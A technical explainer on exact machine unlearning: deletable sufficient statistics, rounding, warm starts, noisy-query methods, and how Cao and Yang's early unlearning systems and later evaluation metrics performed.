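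The least-squares correction fails when a row's leverage is 1. SAS (2019), the maker of a statistics package, gives the example of a table with two rows and two columns. The penalty prevents this failure because the matrix for the remaining data always has an inverse when λ is above 0, so any row can be removed. A more general version, the Sherman-Morrison-Woodbury formula, removes several rows in one step.

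Correcting the inverse takes on the order of d² operations, regardless of the number of rows. Schelter's system also takes on the order of d² operations, but it keeps a different training state. It stores Xᵀy and a factorisation of XᵀX + λI into two matrices, Q and R, that make the equations easy to solve, and it updates the factors after each deletion. Retraining on n rows takes on the order of nd² operations because it has to rebuild XᵀX.

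Schelter's exactness condition holds λ fixed. In practice, people often choose λ by trying several values and comparing errors on held-out data, and the deleted example may have influenced that choice. Schelter assumes that removing one user's data will not require a different λ. That is reasonable if the aim is a good model, but the result is identical to retraining only if retraining uses the old λ.

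Bhattacharjee and colleagues redo the choice. If the score is the squared error on a validation set, which is data set aside for such comparisons, the system can compute it for any w from three more sums:

Σ(yⱼ − xⱼw)² = Σyⱼ² − 2wᵀΣxⱼᵀyⱼ + wᵀ(Σxⱼᵀxⱼ)w.

After a deletion, the system recomputes the score for each λ and picks the best λ again. If the score is the number of correct predictions, it can't be computed from a fixed set of sums, because whether a prediction is correct depends on w. The system therefore also stores each validation example's features and the top class's lead over the runner-up. A small change in w can overturn only a small lead, so the system rechecks only the examples with small leads. In 2,400 deletion requests on three image datasets, this procedure always matched a full rerun up to rounding. The tested system also assigned its own labels to unlabelled images and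 rechecked those labels in the same way.

### Why the model alone is not enough

The sums are much larger than the model. Ridge regression with 1,000 input columns has 1,000 coefficients for each quantity it predicts, but XᵀX has a million entries, about half of them distinct. A system that saved only the coefficients could not delete examples exactly. Suppose one training set consists of two rows with input 1 and targets 1 and −1, and another contains each of those rows twice. Both give w = 0. With λ = 1, retraining without one of the rows with target 1 gives w = −1/2 for the first set and −1/4 for the second. The old model and the deletion request are the same in both cases, so no procedure that has only those can get both answers right.

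The same problem arises in larger cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a system able to answer every possible single deletion from ridge regression exactly has to store on the order of d² numbers, so XᵀX is about as small as the training state can be. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* proves a related result for approximate unlearning. It constructs a collection of datasets for which the ridge coefficients are always 0 and so contain no information about the data. An unlearning procedure without access to the dataset therefore has to keep extra information about it. According to *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026), exact deletion needs the products of pairs of features in XᵀX as well as the feature totals.

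### Averages inside the sums

Some formulas use averages over the whole dataset inside every term. One example is the method that LensKit, an open-source recommendation system, uses to measure how similar two films are. LensKit first adjusts the ratings for generous users and popular films. If user i gives film k the rating rᵢₖ, the adjusted rating is

aᵢₖ = rᵢₖ − μᵢ − ηₖ + g,

where μᵢ is the user's average rating, ηₖ is the film's and g is the average of all ratings. The similarity of films k and l is the cosine of the angle between their columns of adjusted ratings,

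sim(k, l) = Σ aᵢₖaᵢₗ / (√Σ aᵢₖ² × √Σ aᵢₗ²).

It is near 1 if people who like one film more than expected tend to like the other too.

The three sums in this formula are easy to store but hard to update. Deleting any rating changes g, and g appears in every term, so every term changes. Cao and Yang therefore multiplied out the products and moved the film averages and g outside the sums. With cₖ short for ηₖ − g, the top of the fraction becomes

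Sₖₗ − cₖSₗ − cₗSₖ + cₖcₗN,

and the first sum under the root becomes Sₖₖ − 2cₖSₖ + cₖ²N. Here N is the number of users, Sₖ is the sum of rᵢₖ − μᵢ over all users, Sₖₖ is the sum of its squares, and Sₖₗ is the sum of the products for the two films. With Sₗ and Sₗₗ, that makes five sums per pair of films. The system keeps the averages separately and inserts their current values whenever it computes a similarity.

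The sums still include each user's average, which is manageable because it depends only on that user's ratings. Suppose a user rated three films 5, 3 and 1, with an average of 3, and withdraws the 5. The average falls to 2. The user's contribution to Sₖ changes from 3 − 3 = 0 to 3 − 2 = 1 for the second film, and from −2 to −1 for the third. The system must remove the user's old terms for all three films and add new ones for the remaining two. This requires the user's other ratings, but nobody else's.

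Cao and Yang's printed formula uses the same N and Sₖ for every pair of films, which is correct only if every user has rated every film. Most entries in real rating tables are missing, and LensKit sets their adjusted ratings to 0. The numerator then sums over the users who rated both films, while each square root sums over all users who rated one of them. To get the right value, a system needs separate versions of N, Sₖ and Sₗ for each pair, restricted to the users who rated both films.

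Schelter's recommendation system avoids these complications by recording only whether a person has used an item. It counts how many people used each item and how many used both items in each pair. The similarity of two items is the number of people who used both divided by the number who used at least one. If 10 people have read one book, 8 another and 6 both, the similarity is 6/(10 + 8 − 6) = 0.5. Forgetting one person who read both changes it to 5/(9 + 7 − 5), or about 0.45. Forgetting someone who read 20 books affects only the counts for those books and for pairs among them.

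In 2026, Tavory and colleagues used the same technique as Cao and Yang. Their system stores the errors of a simpler model in bins, and it sorts every example more than once so that finer bins can correct what coarser ones leave over. Suppose three examples with errors 2, 4 and 9 share a first-level bin, whose mean is 5, and the last two also share a second-level bin. The second bin should hold what is left after the first correction, which is (4 − 5) + (9 − 5) = 3. A deletion would change the 5, so instead of the 3 the system stores the plain sum, 13, and the number of examples the two bins share, 2. It computes 13 − 2 × 5 = 3 when needed. After the 9 is deleted, the plain sum is 4, the overlap is 1 and the first mean is 3, which gives 4 − 3 = 1, the same value as rebuilding from the two remaining examples.

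### Rounding

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but most numerical software uses double-precision numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits. If a training set contains the numbers 10¹⁶ and 1, their sum needs 17 digits, so the computer rounds it to 10¹⁶. Subtracting 10¹⁶ to delete the first number then leaves 0, but retraining would give 1. The updated sum therefore still depends on the deleted number.

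Retraining also introduces rounding errors. Adding 10¹⁶, 1 and 1 in that order gives 10¹⁶, but adding the two ones first gives 10¹⁶ + 2. Two correct retraining runs can therefore differ in their last digits if they read the rows in a different order or divide them differently among processors.

With ordinary data the differences are tiny. In Cao and Yang's tests on film ratings, the similarities after a deletion were within 10⁻⁶ of the recomputed ones, and the recommendations were identical. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 240 requests to their full system, which was trained on a standard collection of small photographs, and its weights stayed within 6 × 10⁻¹² of those from a rerun. Such differences matter most when a system makes a yes-or-no choice, because a tiny error can put a feature on the wrong side of a threshold.

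Whole numbers avoid the problem because integer addition is exact as long as the total fits in memory, its order does not matter, and subtraction reverses it. Counts are already whole numbers, so the stored totals for the spam filter and for Schelter's book recommendations have no rounding error. For other data, the system can round each term to a fixed grid before adding it. For example, it could multiply every term by 2²⁰, round to the nearest whole number and add the results as 64-bit integers, which can hold totals up to about 8.8 × 10¹². The rounding of an example's term then depends on that example alone, so it becomes part of the function gₖ, and the proof applies to what the computer does. The model differs very slightly from one trained without the grid, but deletion exactly matches retraining with the same grid.

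Tavory and colleagues state that after a deletion their system's predictions are bitwise identical to those of a rebuilt system. Their proof assumes that addition is exact. This holds for the counts in their bins, but the bins also store sums of prediction errors, which are usually fractions, so the claim is strictly true only if the system adds those exactly too.

For ridge regression, exact totals don't guarantee the same weights as retraining if the system keeps correcting a stored inverse, because each correction rounds again and the errors can build up. To match retraining bit for bit, the system has to update XᵀX and Xᵀy as integers and solve for w from scratch each time, with the same software as the retraining run. Each solve takes about d³/3 operations, while correcting the inverse takes a multiple of d².

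## What happens when each query depends on earlier answers?

In the summation form, a designer fixes every sum before training starts. Many learning algorithms do not fit this form because they improve a model step by step, and the sums they need at each step depend on the current model, so their queries are adaptive. The most common example is gradient descent, which starts from initial parameters and calculates how the error on each training example changes as the parameters change. It then averages the results, moves the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the average error, and repeats the calculation with the new parameters.

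### Two steps of gradient descent

*From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (Ullah and Arora, 2023) uses the first two steps of gradient descent to show where subtraction fails. A dataset of three numbers, 2, 4 and 9, is enough to follow the argument. Let the model be a single number w, and let the error on an example z be ½(w − z)², so that its gradient, or slope, is w − z. Training starts at w = 0, and each step subtracts half of the average gradient from w.

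| | Training on 2, 4, 9 | Retraining on 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients in step 1 | −2, −4, −9 | −2, −4 |
| w after step 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Gradients in step 2 | 0.5, −1.5, −6.5 | −0.5, −2.5 |
| w after step 2 | 3.75 | 2.25 |

Suppose the operator saved the sum of the gradients at each step, −15 and −7.5, and someone asks to delete 9. In step 1, subtracting −9 from −15 leaves −6, the average over the two remaining examples is −3, and w becomes 1.5, as in retraining. In step 2, subtracting −6.5 from −7.5 leaves −1, which would give w = 1.75 instead of the 2.25 that retraining gives. The saved sum contains gradients at w = 2.5, but retraining computes them at w = 1.5, so the gradients for 2 and 4 are different too. To correct step 2 and each later step, the operator has to compute a new gradient for every remaining example.

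In this case, the sum of the gradients is nw minus the sum of the numbers, so a system that stores the count n and that second sum can compute the total gradient at any w and replay the whole run. The same method works for least squares if the system stores XᵀX and Xᵀy. It doesn't work for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, where an example with input x and label y (0 or 1) has the gradient x(1/(1 + e^(−xw)) − y). Because w is multiplied by each example's own input inside the exponential, the terms can't be reduced to a few totals that hold for every w. Neural networks have the same problem.

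### Continuing from the old model

Cao and Yang write an adaptive algorithm as a chain of states. A state s is whatever the algorithm carries from one step to the next, such as the current parameters. It determines the functions gₛ that the algorithm will sum over the data, and the sums determine the next state:

next state = Learn(Σ gₛ,₁(xⱼ, yⱼ), …, Σ gₛ,ₘ(xⱼ, yⱼ)).

The algorithm repeats this until it converges, meaning that further steps no longer change the state, or hardly change it.

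Deleting one example usually changes a converged state only slightly, so they correct that state instead of replaying the run from the beginning. They subtract the deleted example's terms from the sums that produced the final state and compute a corrected state S′. If S′ meets the convergence condition on the remaining data, the update is finished. Otherwise the algorithm resumes from S′. Starting an iterative algorithm from an old result is called a warm start.

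A warm start can save many steps. PJScan, one of the systems Cao and Yang modified, detects malicious PDF files with a support vector machine. Cao and Yang fed the old coefficients back into the solver, and it converged in 2.4 iterations on average, compared with 42 for retraining. They expected similar savings for any iterative algorithm that converges reliably.

In Cao and Yang's analysis, whether the result is complete depends on how many end states the algorithm has. A support vector machine has a single best solution, so a resumed run and a fresh run must both reach it. Other algorithms have several possible end states, and which one they reach depends on where they start. For these, Cao and Yang argue that unlearning is complete if retraining could have started from S′. One possible retraining run then starts at S′, takes the same steps as the resumed run and ends in the same state,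 which is enough for their definition of completeness.

Cao and Yang concede that the method may fail if the algorithm chooses its starting state by a rule that could never select S′, if it does not converge, or if the resumed run reaches an end state that no retraining run reaches. They expect these cases to be rare because practical algorithms have to converge from many starting points anyway. That is a reasonable answer about convergence, but it does not show how often retraining would reach each end state.

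### A clustering of four points

K-means clustering, which Cao and Yang use as an example of an algorithm that can reach several end states, illustrates the problem. To divide points into k groups, it starts with k centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Each average is a sum of points divided by a count, so a deleted point's contribution is easy to subtract.

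Suppose k-means with k = 2 runs on the points 0, 2, 5 and 6, using two different data points, picked at random, as the starting centres. All six possible starts end with the groups {0, 2} and {5, 6}. For instance, the start at 5 and 6 first groups 0, 2 and 5 together. Their average is about 2.33, so 5 is now closer to the centre at 6 and changes group.

Now someone asks to delete 6. Subtracting it from its group's sum and count moves that group's centre from 5.5 to 5, and the other centre stays at 1. These centres have already converged on the remaining points, so the warm start always returns {0, 2} and {5}. Retraining on 0, 2 and 5 has three possible starts. Starting at 0 and 5 or at 2 and 5 gives the same groups as the warm start. Starting at 0 and 2 puts 5 with 2, which moves the second centre to 3.5. The point 2 is then closer to 3.5 than to 0, so the run ends with {0} and {2, 5}.

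Retraining therefore gives the groups {0, 2} and {5} with probability 2/3 and {0} and {2, 5} with probability 1/3, while the warm start always gives {0, 2} and {5}. The warm start meets Cao and Yang's criterion because retraining can produce the same groups. Their proof does not quite cover this case, since one of the centres in S′ is 1, which is not a data point and so not a possible start, but a run that starts at 0 and 5 reaches the same groups. The warm start fails Ginart and colleagues' test because its results do not have the same distribution as those of retraining.

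The missing third matters because the probabilities after a warm start depend on which point the operator deleted. Suppose the original data had been −1.5, 0, 2 and 5. Four of the six starts then end with {−1.5, 0} and {2, 5}, and the other two with {−1.5, 0, 2} and {5}. If the operator deletes −1.5 and resumes, both groupings are already stable without it. The remaining data are again 0, 2 and 5:

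| How the operator got to a model of 0, 2 and 5 | {0, 2} and {5} | {0} and {2, 5} |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Deleted 6 and resumed | 1 | 0 |
| Deleted −1.5 and resumed | 1/3 | 2/3 |

An exact method would produce the same probabilities in every row. Here, the warm start keeps some information about the deleted point. Someone who knows the method and the remaining points, and who sees the groups {0} and {2, 5}, can conclude that the deleted point was not 6.

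The warm start after deleting 6 gives the better clustering. The squared distances from the points to their centres add up to 2 for {0, 2} and {5}, and to 4.5 for the alternative. An operator who only wants good groups might prefer the warm start to retraining.

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) found the same dependence on the past in larger models. It examined unlearning methods that, like a warm start, work from the trained model. Their results depended on the order in which the model had learned its data, and forgetting was hardest when the unwanted examples came last.

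### When there is only one optimum

When there is a single best solution, the starting point should not matter, and Cao and Yang's argument is sound as long as the solver reaches that solution. Iterative solvers normally stop slightly short of it, once their steps become small enough.

If the earlier gradient descent run on 2, 4 and 9 stops as soon as a step changes w by less than 0.1, it ends at about 4.92, close to the mean of 5. After a request to delete 9, Cao and Yang's method redoes the last step without the 9 and continues towards the new mean, 3, stopping at about 3.06. Retraining starts from 0 and stops at about 2.91. Both are acceptable approximations of 3, but the resumed run ends above 3 only because the deleted 9 had raised the model it started from.

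A stricter stopping rule shrinks this gap, and if both runs go on long enough, rounding may bring them to the same number. A system can get equality without relying on rounding by solving for the optimum directly, as ridge regression does, or by tracking the solution exactly while removing the example, as Cauwenberghs and Poggio did for support vector machines.

Neel and colleagues accept that a gap remains and hide it by adding random noise to the parameters before publishing them, which gives an approximate guarantee. The noise has to be large enough to hide the gap, so it reduces accuracy. If the error function is too flat around its minimum, they first add a penalty on large parameters. The penalty reduces the noise needed but also moves the minimum, so they have to balance the two effects.

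### Making the old answers reusable

Adding noise during training can also make an adaptive algorithm *exactly* deletable. Deletion is hard for adaptive algorithms because a changed answer changes the model, which changes the queries at every later step. If the answer to a query stayed the same after a deletion, nothing after it would have to change. Removing an example almost always changes an exact sum, but a noisy sum can stay the same because the same noisy number could often have come from the sum with or without that example.

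Ullah, Mai and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability*, turned this into a method for gradient descent, and Ullah and Arora extended it to other adaptive queries. During training, the system computes the exact answer u to each query and adds random noise from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to get r. It computes the next model from r alone, and saves u, r and the model. To delete an example, the system goes back to the first step and works forwards:

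1. Subtract the example's term from u to get the correct new answer u′. The model at this step is still the old one, so the other examples' terms have not changed.
2. Compare how likely r is as a noisy version of u′ and as a noisy version of u. If it is at least as likely for u′, keep it. Otherwise keep it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods. If r survives, the next model is also unchanged, so go on to the next step.
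3. If r does not survive, replace it with u + u′ − r, its mirror image about the midpoint of u and u′, and retrain from this step on the remaining data.

Suppose u is 50, u′ is 49, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A saved r of 47 is always kept, because it is more likely to come from 49 than from 50. An r of 53 is kept with probability 0.87, and otherwise the system replaces it with 46, its mirror image around 49.5. On average, about 8% of answers are replaced. The old run produces values above 49.5 more often than a new run would, and the test removes exactly that excess. Mirroring moves the excess below 49.5, where values were too rare, so the final r has the same distribution as a fresh noisy answer centered at 49. Probabilists call this a reflection coupling. The 2021 paper gives the correct formulas, but the 2023 paper prints the likelihood ratio upside down and the mirror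 step with the wrong sign.

If r survives at every step, the model stays the same and only the saved exact sums change. The deletion is still exact because the procedure checks the whole path from its first step, unlike a warm start, which begins at the old end state. Each path is therefore as likely as it would be in retraining. The guarantee also covers the saved state.

Ullah and Arora note that k-means fits the method because each new centre comes from sums over the points. The method would be useless on four points, since deleting the point 6 moves a centre by 0.5 and only very heavy noise could mask that shift. In a cluster of 100,000 points, deleting one point hardly moves the average, so a little noise is enough.

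### Fewer tests with running totals

In ordinary gradient descent, every example contributes to every step, so a deletion has to pass a test at each step. In the 2021 analysis, the probability of retraining grows with the square root of the number of steps.

To reduce the number of tests, Ullah and Arora use algorithms that go through the data once, in random order, with one new example per step. One of these, dual averaging, sets the parameters after step t to the starting parameters minus a constant times the sum of the first t gradients, each computed at the model of its own step. The algorithm needs only a running total of the gradients. But each example's gradient stays in all later totals, so adding separate noise to every total would again require a test at every later step.

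The algorithm therefore adds the noise to blocks of examples. With eight examples, the blocks are the single examples, the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, the two halves, and the whole set. The seventh total is the sum of block 1–4, block 5–6 and example 7, each with its own noise, and other totals reuse the same noisy blocks. This method, called the binary tree mechanism, comes from research on differential privacy. Each example belongs to only one block of each size, and a training set of a million examples has about 20 sizes, so a deletion needs about 20 tests. If each total had separate noise, a deletion could need a million.

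To delete an example, the system replaces it with the last example in the random order and removes the last position. Since every order was equally likely to begin with, the remaining data are still in random order. The system then corrects the blocks that contain the replaced example and tests them from smallest to largest. If all the tests succeed, the deletion takes two gradient computations. If one fails, the system retrains from the next example onwards.

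### What the guarantee assumes and costs

The main result covers a single request, which must not depend on how training went. Ullah and Arora extend it to a stream of insertions and deletions, but these requests must not depend on the algorithm's output either.

The algorithm also needs a limit B on how much one example can change the answer to a query. Without this limit, deletion is still exact but may almost always lead to retraining, because an outlier with a huge gradient shifts the sum by more than the noise can hide. Many practical systems enforce a limit by clipping, or scaling down any gradient above a certain size.

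The noise makes the model less accurate, and the parameter ρ sets how much. A learning algorithm is ρ-stable in total variation if changing one example changes the probability of any set of outcomes by at most ρ. Less noise makes ρ larger, and with the tree the probability of retraining is at most ρ times about log₂ n. For smooth, convex error functions, which have no kinks and no separate local minima, the expected error above the best possible is, up to constants and logarithms,

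1/√n + √d/(nρ),

where n is the number of examples and d the number of parameters. The first term comes from having a finite sample, and even an algorithm without noise has it. The second comes from the noise. With a million examples and 100 parameters, the two terms are equal at ρ = 0.01, and the bound on the probability of retraining is then about 20%. An operator who wants to retrain ten times less often has to accept a second term ten times as large.

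For logistic regression, Ullah and Arora first compress the inputs with a random projection and get a bound that does not depend on d. The noise then increases the error by at most constant and logarithmic factors, even when the expected work per deletion is only about n^(3/4) gradients, or roughly 32,000 for a million examples. For error functions with kinks, such as the one that support vector machines use, the noise term is always the larger of the two.

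Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable with this approach. Ullah and colleagues proved in 2021 that, on some datasets, any ρ-stable algorithm has an error of at least order 1/(ρn). The accuracy results rely on convexity, but exactness does not.

The method also needs a lot of memory, because the tree stores a model for every example. For a million examples and 100 parameters, the models alone take up 100 million numbers, about as many as in a dataset with 100 columns. Ullah and Arora compare the number of gradient computations but not storage.

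An operator cannot apply the method to a model already trained by ordinary gradient descent, because there are no noisy answers to reuse.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026), in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the tree to systems that learn by trial and error from one user after another. Their example is an online shop where each customer's choices affect which products later customers are recommended. The system keeps running totals of situations, recommendations and rewards, and adds noise to them in blocks. Because customers arrive in a fixed order, the system cannot move the last customer into a deleted customer's place. It instead puts in a dummy whose data the designer chooses, and "exact" means identical to a history with the dummy in that place. With a million customers and ρ = 0.01, the probability of retraining is about 6%. The noise reduces the shop's reward by an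 amount proportional to 1/ρ, and they prove that every ρ-stable algorithm for this problem has a loss of that kind.

Retraining is harder here than with a fixed dataset. The proof treats a customer's data as a list of reactions to every possible series of recommendations, so a retraining run can look up what the customer would have done. A real shop has recorded only the reactions to the recommendations it made. In the 6% of cases where a test fails, the shop would have to know how all later customers would have responded to different recommendations.

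## How well did the first unlearning systems work?

Cao and Yang tested their method on four existing programs, which they modified to support deletion. They changed less than 1% of each program's code. LensKit recommends films, a re-implementation of Zozzle detects malicious JavaScript, PJScan detects malicious PDF files, and the fourth program filters spam posts on Facebook. They chose real programs because these often combine several learning steps or use non-standard formulas.

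| Program | Retraining | Deleting one example | Speedup | Agreement with the reference system | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LensKit (largest dataset) | 4 min 56 s | 45 s | 6.6 | 100% | 302 |
| Zozzle | 1 day 2 h | 0.987 s | 95,000 | 100% | 21 |
| Spam filter | 30 min | 0.0215 s | 84,000 | 99.4% | 33 |
| PJScan | 0.157 s | 0.156 s | 1 | 100% | 30 |

Cao and Yang corrupted the training data of the three detectors, saw detection get worse, and then deleted the corrupted examples. The result should be compared with the system before the corruption, because retraining without the added examples would use the same data. Cao and Yang knew which examples to delete because they had added them, but an operator would first have to find them, which they treat as a separate problem.

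### Film recommendations

The LensKit tests used three sets of film ratings from the website MovieLens.

| Ratings | Users | Films | Retraining | Deleting one rating | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 4.2 s | 931 ms | 4.5 |
| 1 million | 6,000 | 4,000 | 30 s | 6.1 s | 4.9 |
| 10 million | 72,000 | 10,000 | 4 min 56 s | 45 s | 6.6 |

These speedups are far below what the analysis predicted. The similarity of two films is a sum over all users, and a deletion only corrects the stored sum, so the speedup should grow in proportion to the number of users. Cao and Yang attribute the shortfall to missing ratings, and the dataset sizes support this explanation. In the largest dataset, the average user rated 139 of the 10,000 films. If retraining skips the missing entries, it processes about 139² pairs of ratings per user, or 1.4 billion in total. That is about 14 for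 each pair of films, rather than one for each of the 72,000 users. Deletion is also slow because every similarity depends on the average of all ratings, so the system recomputes 100 million similarities to forget one rating.

If a person with 139 ratings leaves altogether, deleting the ratings one by one would take about 104 minutes, while retraining takes five. Instead, the system would have to correct the sums for all 139 ratings first and then recompute the similarities once.

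Cao and Yang expected larger gains on larger collections. For the film database IMDb, with almost 3 million titles, they guessed that unlearning might take several hours and retraining several days. But in their tests, the time per deletion was roughly proportional to the number of film pairs, at 0.3 to 0.45 microseconds per pair. At that rate, one deletion from IMDb, which has 8.7 trillion pairs, would take more than a month.

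To check completeness, they deleted a randomly chosen rating and compared the results with those of retraining without it. They repeated this ten times per dataset. The recommendations were always identical, and the similarities matched to within 10⁻⁶. They also ran a known attack that infers a user's new purchase from changes in the similarities, and after the deletion the attack no longer revealed anything.

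The match is good evidence that unlearning worked for the films the user had rated. In the largest dataset, a film has 1,000 ratings on average, so removing one can change a similarity by about a thousandth. The match is almost no evidence for the other films, because removing one rating in ten million changes the overall average by less than 10⁻⁶, and a system that skipped the update would have matched about as well. The retraining runs probably used the rewritten formula too, since Cao and Yang say the modified LensKit uses it whenever it retrains. If so, the comparison could not have caught a mistake in the rewriting itself.

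### Malicious JavaScript

The clearest success was with Zozzle. Cao and Yang trained it on nine tenths of their malware samples and popular websites and tested it on the rest. It selected 2,398 features and caught 93.1% of the malicious test files, with false alarms on 0.5% of the harmless ones. After they corrupted the training data, it caught only 37.8%. Deleting the corrupted samples restored both original rates.

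Cao and Yang also compared the selected features and conditional probabilities, which make up almost all of a naive Bayes classifier, and found no difference from the system trained on clean data. Equal rates alone would not have shown that the models were the same.

Comparing detection rates and conditional probabilities almost establishes that the unlearned classifier is identical to a retrained one, but the classifier also uses the overall shares of malicious and harmless files. Cao and Yang get these shares wrong in their worked example for naive Bayes, though the error doesn't change any prediction. If their code contained the same error, neither comparison would have revealed it.

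Unlearning one sample took under a second. Unlearning takes longer as more samples are deleted, while retraining takes less time because less data remains. Cao and Yang found that retraining was faster once more than 63% of the training set had to be deleted.

### Malicious PDF files

PJScan learns only from malicious files. It draws a sphere around them in a space of features and flags any new file that falls inside. Cao and Yang trained it on half of their 65 malicious files and tested it on the other half. The detection rate was 81.5% at first, fell to 46.2% when 28.2% of the training data were corrupted, and returned to 81.5% after unlearning.

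The warm start cut the average number of iterations from 42 to 2.4, but the running time was 156 milliseconds, against 157 without it, because with so few files the program spent nearly all its time starting up and shutting down. The iteration counts suggest that the warm start would save time on a large collection, but Cao and Yang did not have one to test. They also did not report how PJScan classified harmless files before or after the deletion.

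### Spam, and the problem with trees

The spam filter groups similar posts and computes properties of each group, such as the average time between messages. It then classifies the groups with a decision tree, which sorts items through a series of questions. The data were 217,802 spam posts and 995,630 legitimate ones. Corrupting 1.75% of the training data cut the share of spam that the filter caught from 99.1% to 17.6%. Unlearning raised it to 98.5%.

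This program did not fit the summation form. Its tree learner, C4.5, has no procedure for adding or removing examples. Cao and Yang therefore used VFDT, a tree learner from Domingos and Hulten's *Mining High-Speed Data Streams*. Domingos and Hulten designed VFDT for databases that grow without limit, and it spends constant time on each new example. Cao and Yang changed VFDT to read the corrupted C4.5 tree, then fed it the corrupted posts again with the opposite labels.

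Adding a copy of an example with the opposite label is not equivalent to deleting the example. Suppose a leaf, the end of a branch, holds five legitimate posts and one spam post, and the spam post must be deleted. Deleting it leaves five legitimate posts and no spam, while adding a copy labeled legitimate gives six legitimate posts and one spam post. Legitimate posts lead by five either way, so the leaf gives the same answer, which may help explain why the filter recovered so well. But a tree learner chooses its questions by the mix of labels. After the deletion, the leaf contains only legitimate posts and the branch can end there, whereas after the addition the leaf is still mixed and the learner may split it further.

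The result is inexact for two other reasons. VFDT continued from the corrupted tree instead of starting again, so questions chosen under the influence of the corrupted posts could remain in it. Cao and Yang also say that VFDT would not build the same tree as C4.5 even from the same examples in the same order.

The unlearned filter agreed with the original on 99.4% of test posts. If the tenth of the data used for testing was typical, the two filters differed on about 730 posts. The drop in detected spam accounts for a net change of only about 130 posts, and the false positive rate was 0.4% for both filters, so most of the differences must have cancelled out in the rates. Cao and Yang thought the result was good enough for a spam filter. It probably is for an operator who only wants the filter to work again, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted their posts removed.

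Cao and Yang had no exact method for decision trees, which are among the most widely used models. They wrote that algorithms that do not fit the summation form are rare and that custom methods exist for them. In 2021 Brophy and Lowd still found very little work on fast deletion from trees, and they developed a method for random forests that keeps counts at every node.

### What a matching test set can prove

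Perfect agreement is stronger evidence when the test set is larger. If two detectors disagree on 5% of all files, they still have about an 18% chance (0.95³³) of agreeing on all 33 files in a random sample. PJScan's 100% agreement is therefore weak evidence that its detectors are equivalent. Zozzle's test set had at least 15,000 files, so a disagreement on even one file in a thousand would almost certainly have shown up.

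Even on a large test set, a matching result supports a claim of deletion only if the system would have failed the test without the deletion. The corruption experiments easily meet that condition, since Zozzle had fallen to 37.8%. Deleting one ordinary person's data usually does not, because the model predicts nearly the same with or without it.

In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) used 502 models trained on two datasets to test whether a membership inference attack can detect that an example has been deleted. The attack predicts from a model's responses whether an example was in its training data. They retrained without one chosen example at a time, which guarantees that the example is gone. The attack missed many of these deletions. For 7.8% of the examples, it detected the deletion only when it could read more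 of the network's internal activations.

They also proved a limit on a broad class of tests. Suppose a tester takes d measurements of the models before and after a deletion, and computes a separate weighted sum of them for each of n examples. The sum should be at least a if that example was deleted, and between −b and b if a different one was. With ρ = b/a, the tester needs

d ≥ n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ²).

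For a million examples and ρ = 0.1, that is about 100 measurements. A single number, such as percentage agreement, is not enough even for two examples.

Agreement on outputs can also hide differences inside the model. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten networks from scratch on small photographs, leaving out one of the ten classes, and compared their last hidden layers using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. On images of the missing class, pairs of these networks scored between about 0.78 and 0.84. SCRUB, an approximate unlearning method, produced a network with the right accuracy, 0% on the missing class and 99% on the others. Its score against the retrained networks was 0.52, lower than the original network's score of 0.58 before unlearning. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) also found that unlearned models with accuracy close to the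 retrained model's were still more similar internally to the original.

The difference can have practical effects. Yong and colleagues trained the networks further on five images of the missing class and counted the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on it. A network treated with another approximate method, SSD, needed 25 to 35 passes. Seven of the ten retrained networks needed 44 to 48, and the other three did not reach 90%.

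Completeness is still used, but as one measure among many. In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) define it as Cao and Yang did and list it beside the distance between the models' weights and a membership inference score. These measures can give different results. When Andreou and colleagues removed whole people from a face recognition model, every method's average membership score was within 0.05 of the retrained model's, but on one network, accuracy on the removed people ranged from 0 to 89 percentage points above the retrained model's.

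When training is randomised, a single run is a poor basis for any of these measures. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 models for each image task and applied the same unlearning methods to all of them. Even with a corrected version of SSD, which is deterministic, accuracy on the forgotten class varied between starting models with a standard deviation of roughly 21 percentage points. Random variation between runs is less of a worry for LensKit and Zozzle, whose calculations use no random numbers. But Cao and Yang describe only one split of the data for each of the three detectors, and they repeated the completeness test on different deletions only for LensKit.

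Disagreement with a retrained model is also hard to interpret. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) describes a statistical test that compares the distribution of unlearned models with that of retrained ones. The test detected a difference for every approximate method, but also for models retrained from scratch without the deleted examples, using a different batch size and half as many steps. The spam filter's 0.6% disagreement could likewise come from leftover influence of the corrupted posts or from the switch to VFDT. Cao and Yang could have separated the two by also training VFDT on the clean posts and counting how often it disagreed with C4.5.

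## How can a clustering be made to forget a point?

Restarting k-means from the old centres (a warm start) does not delete a point exactly, because the deleted point helped to place those centres. Ginart and colleagues redesigned k-means so that a deletion either leaves the centres unchanged or requires recomputing only a small part of the training run. They chose clustering as a case study because it is simple and widely used, including on UK Biobank's data. The model is the list of k centres, which they call centroids.

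### Ordinary k-means

The goal of k-means is to place k centres that minimise the loss, the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. Finding the best placement is NP-hard, so programs use Lloyd's algorithm to find a good one. This is the loop from the four-point example, which reassigns the points and then moves the centres. Neither step can raise the loss, so the loop eventually stops, but the result depends on the starting centres.

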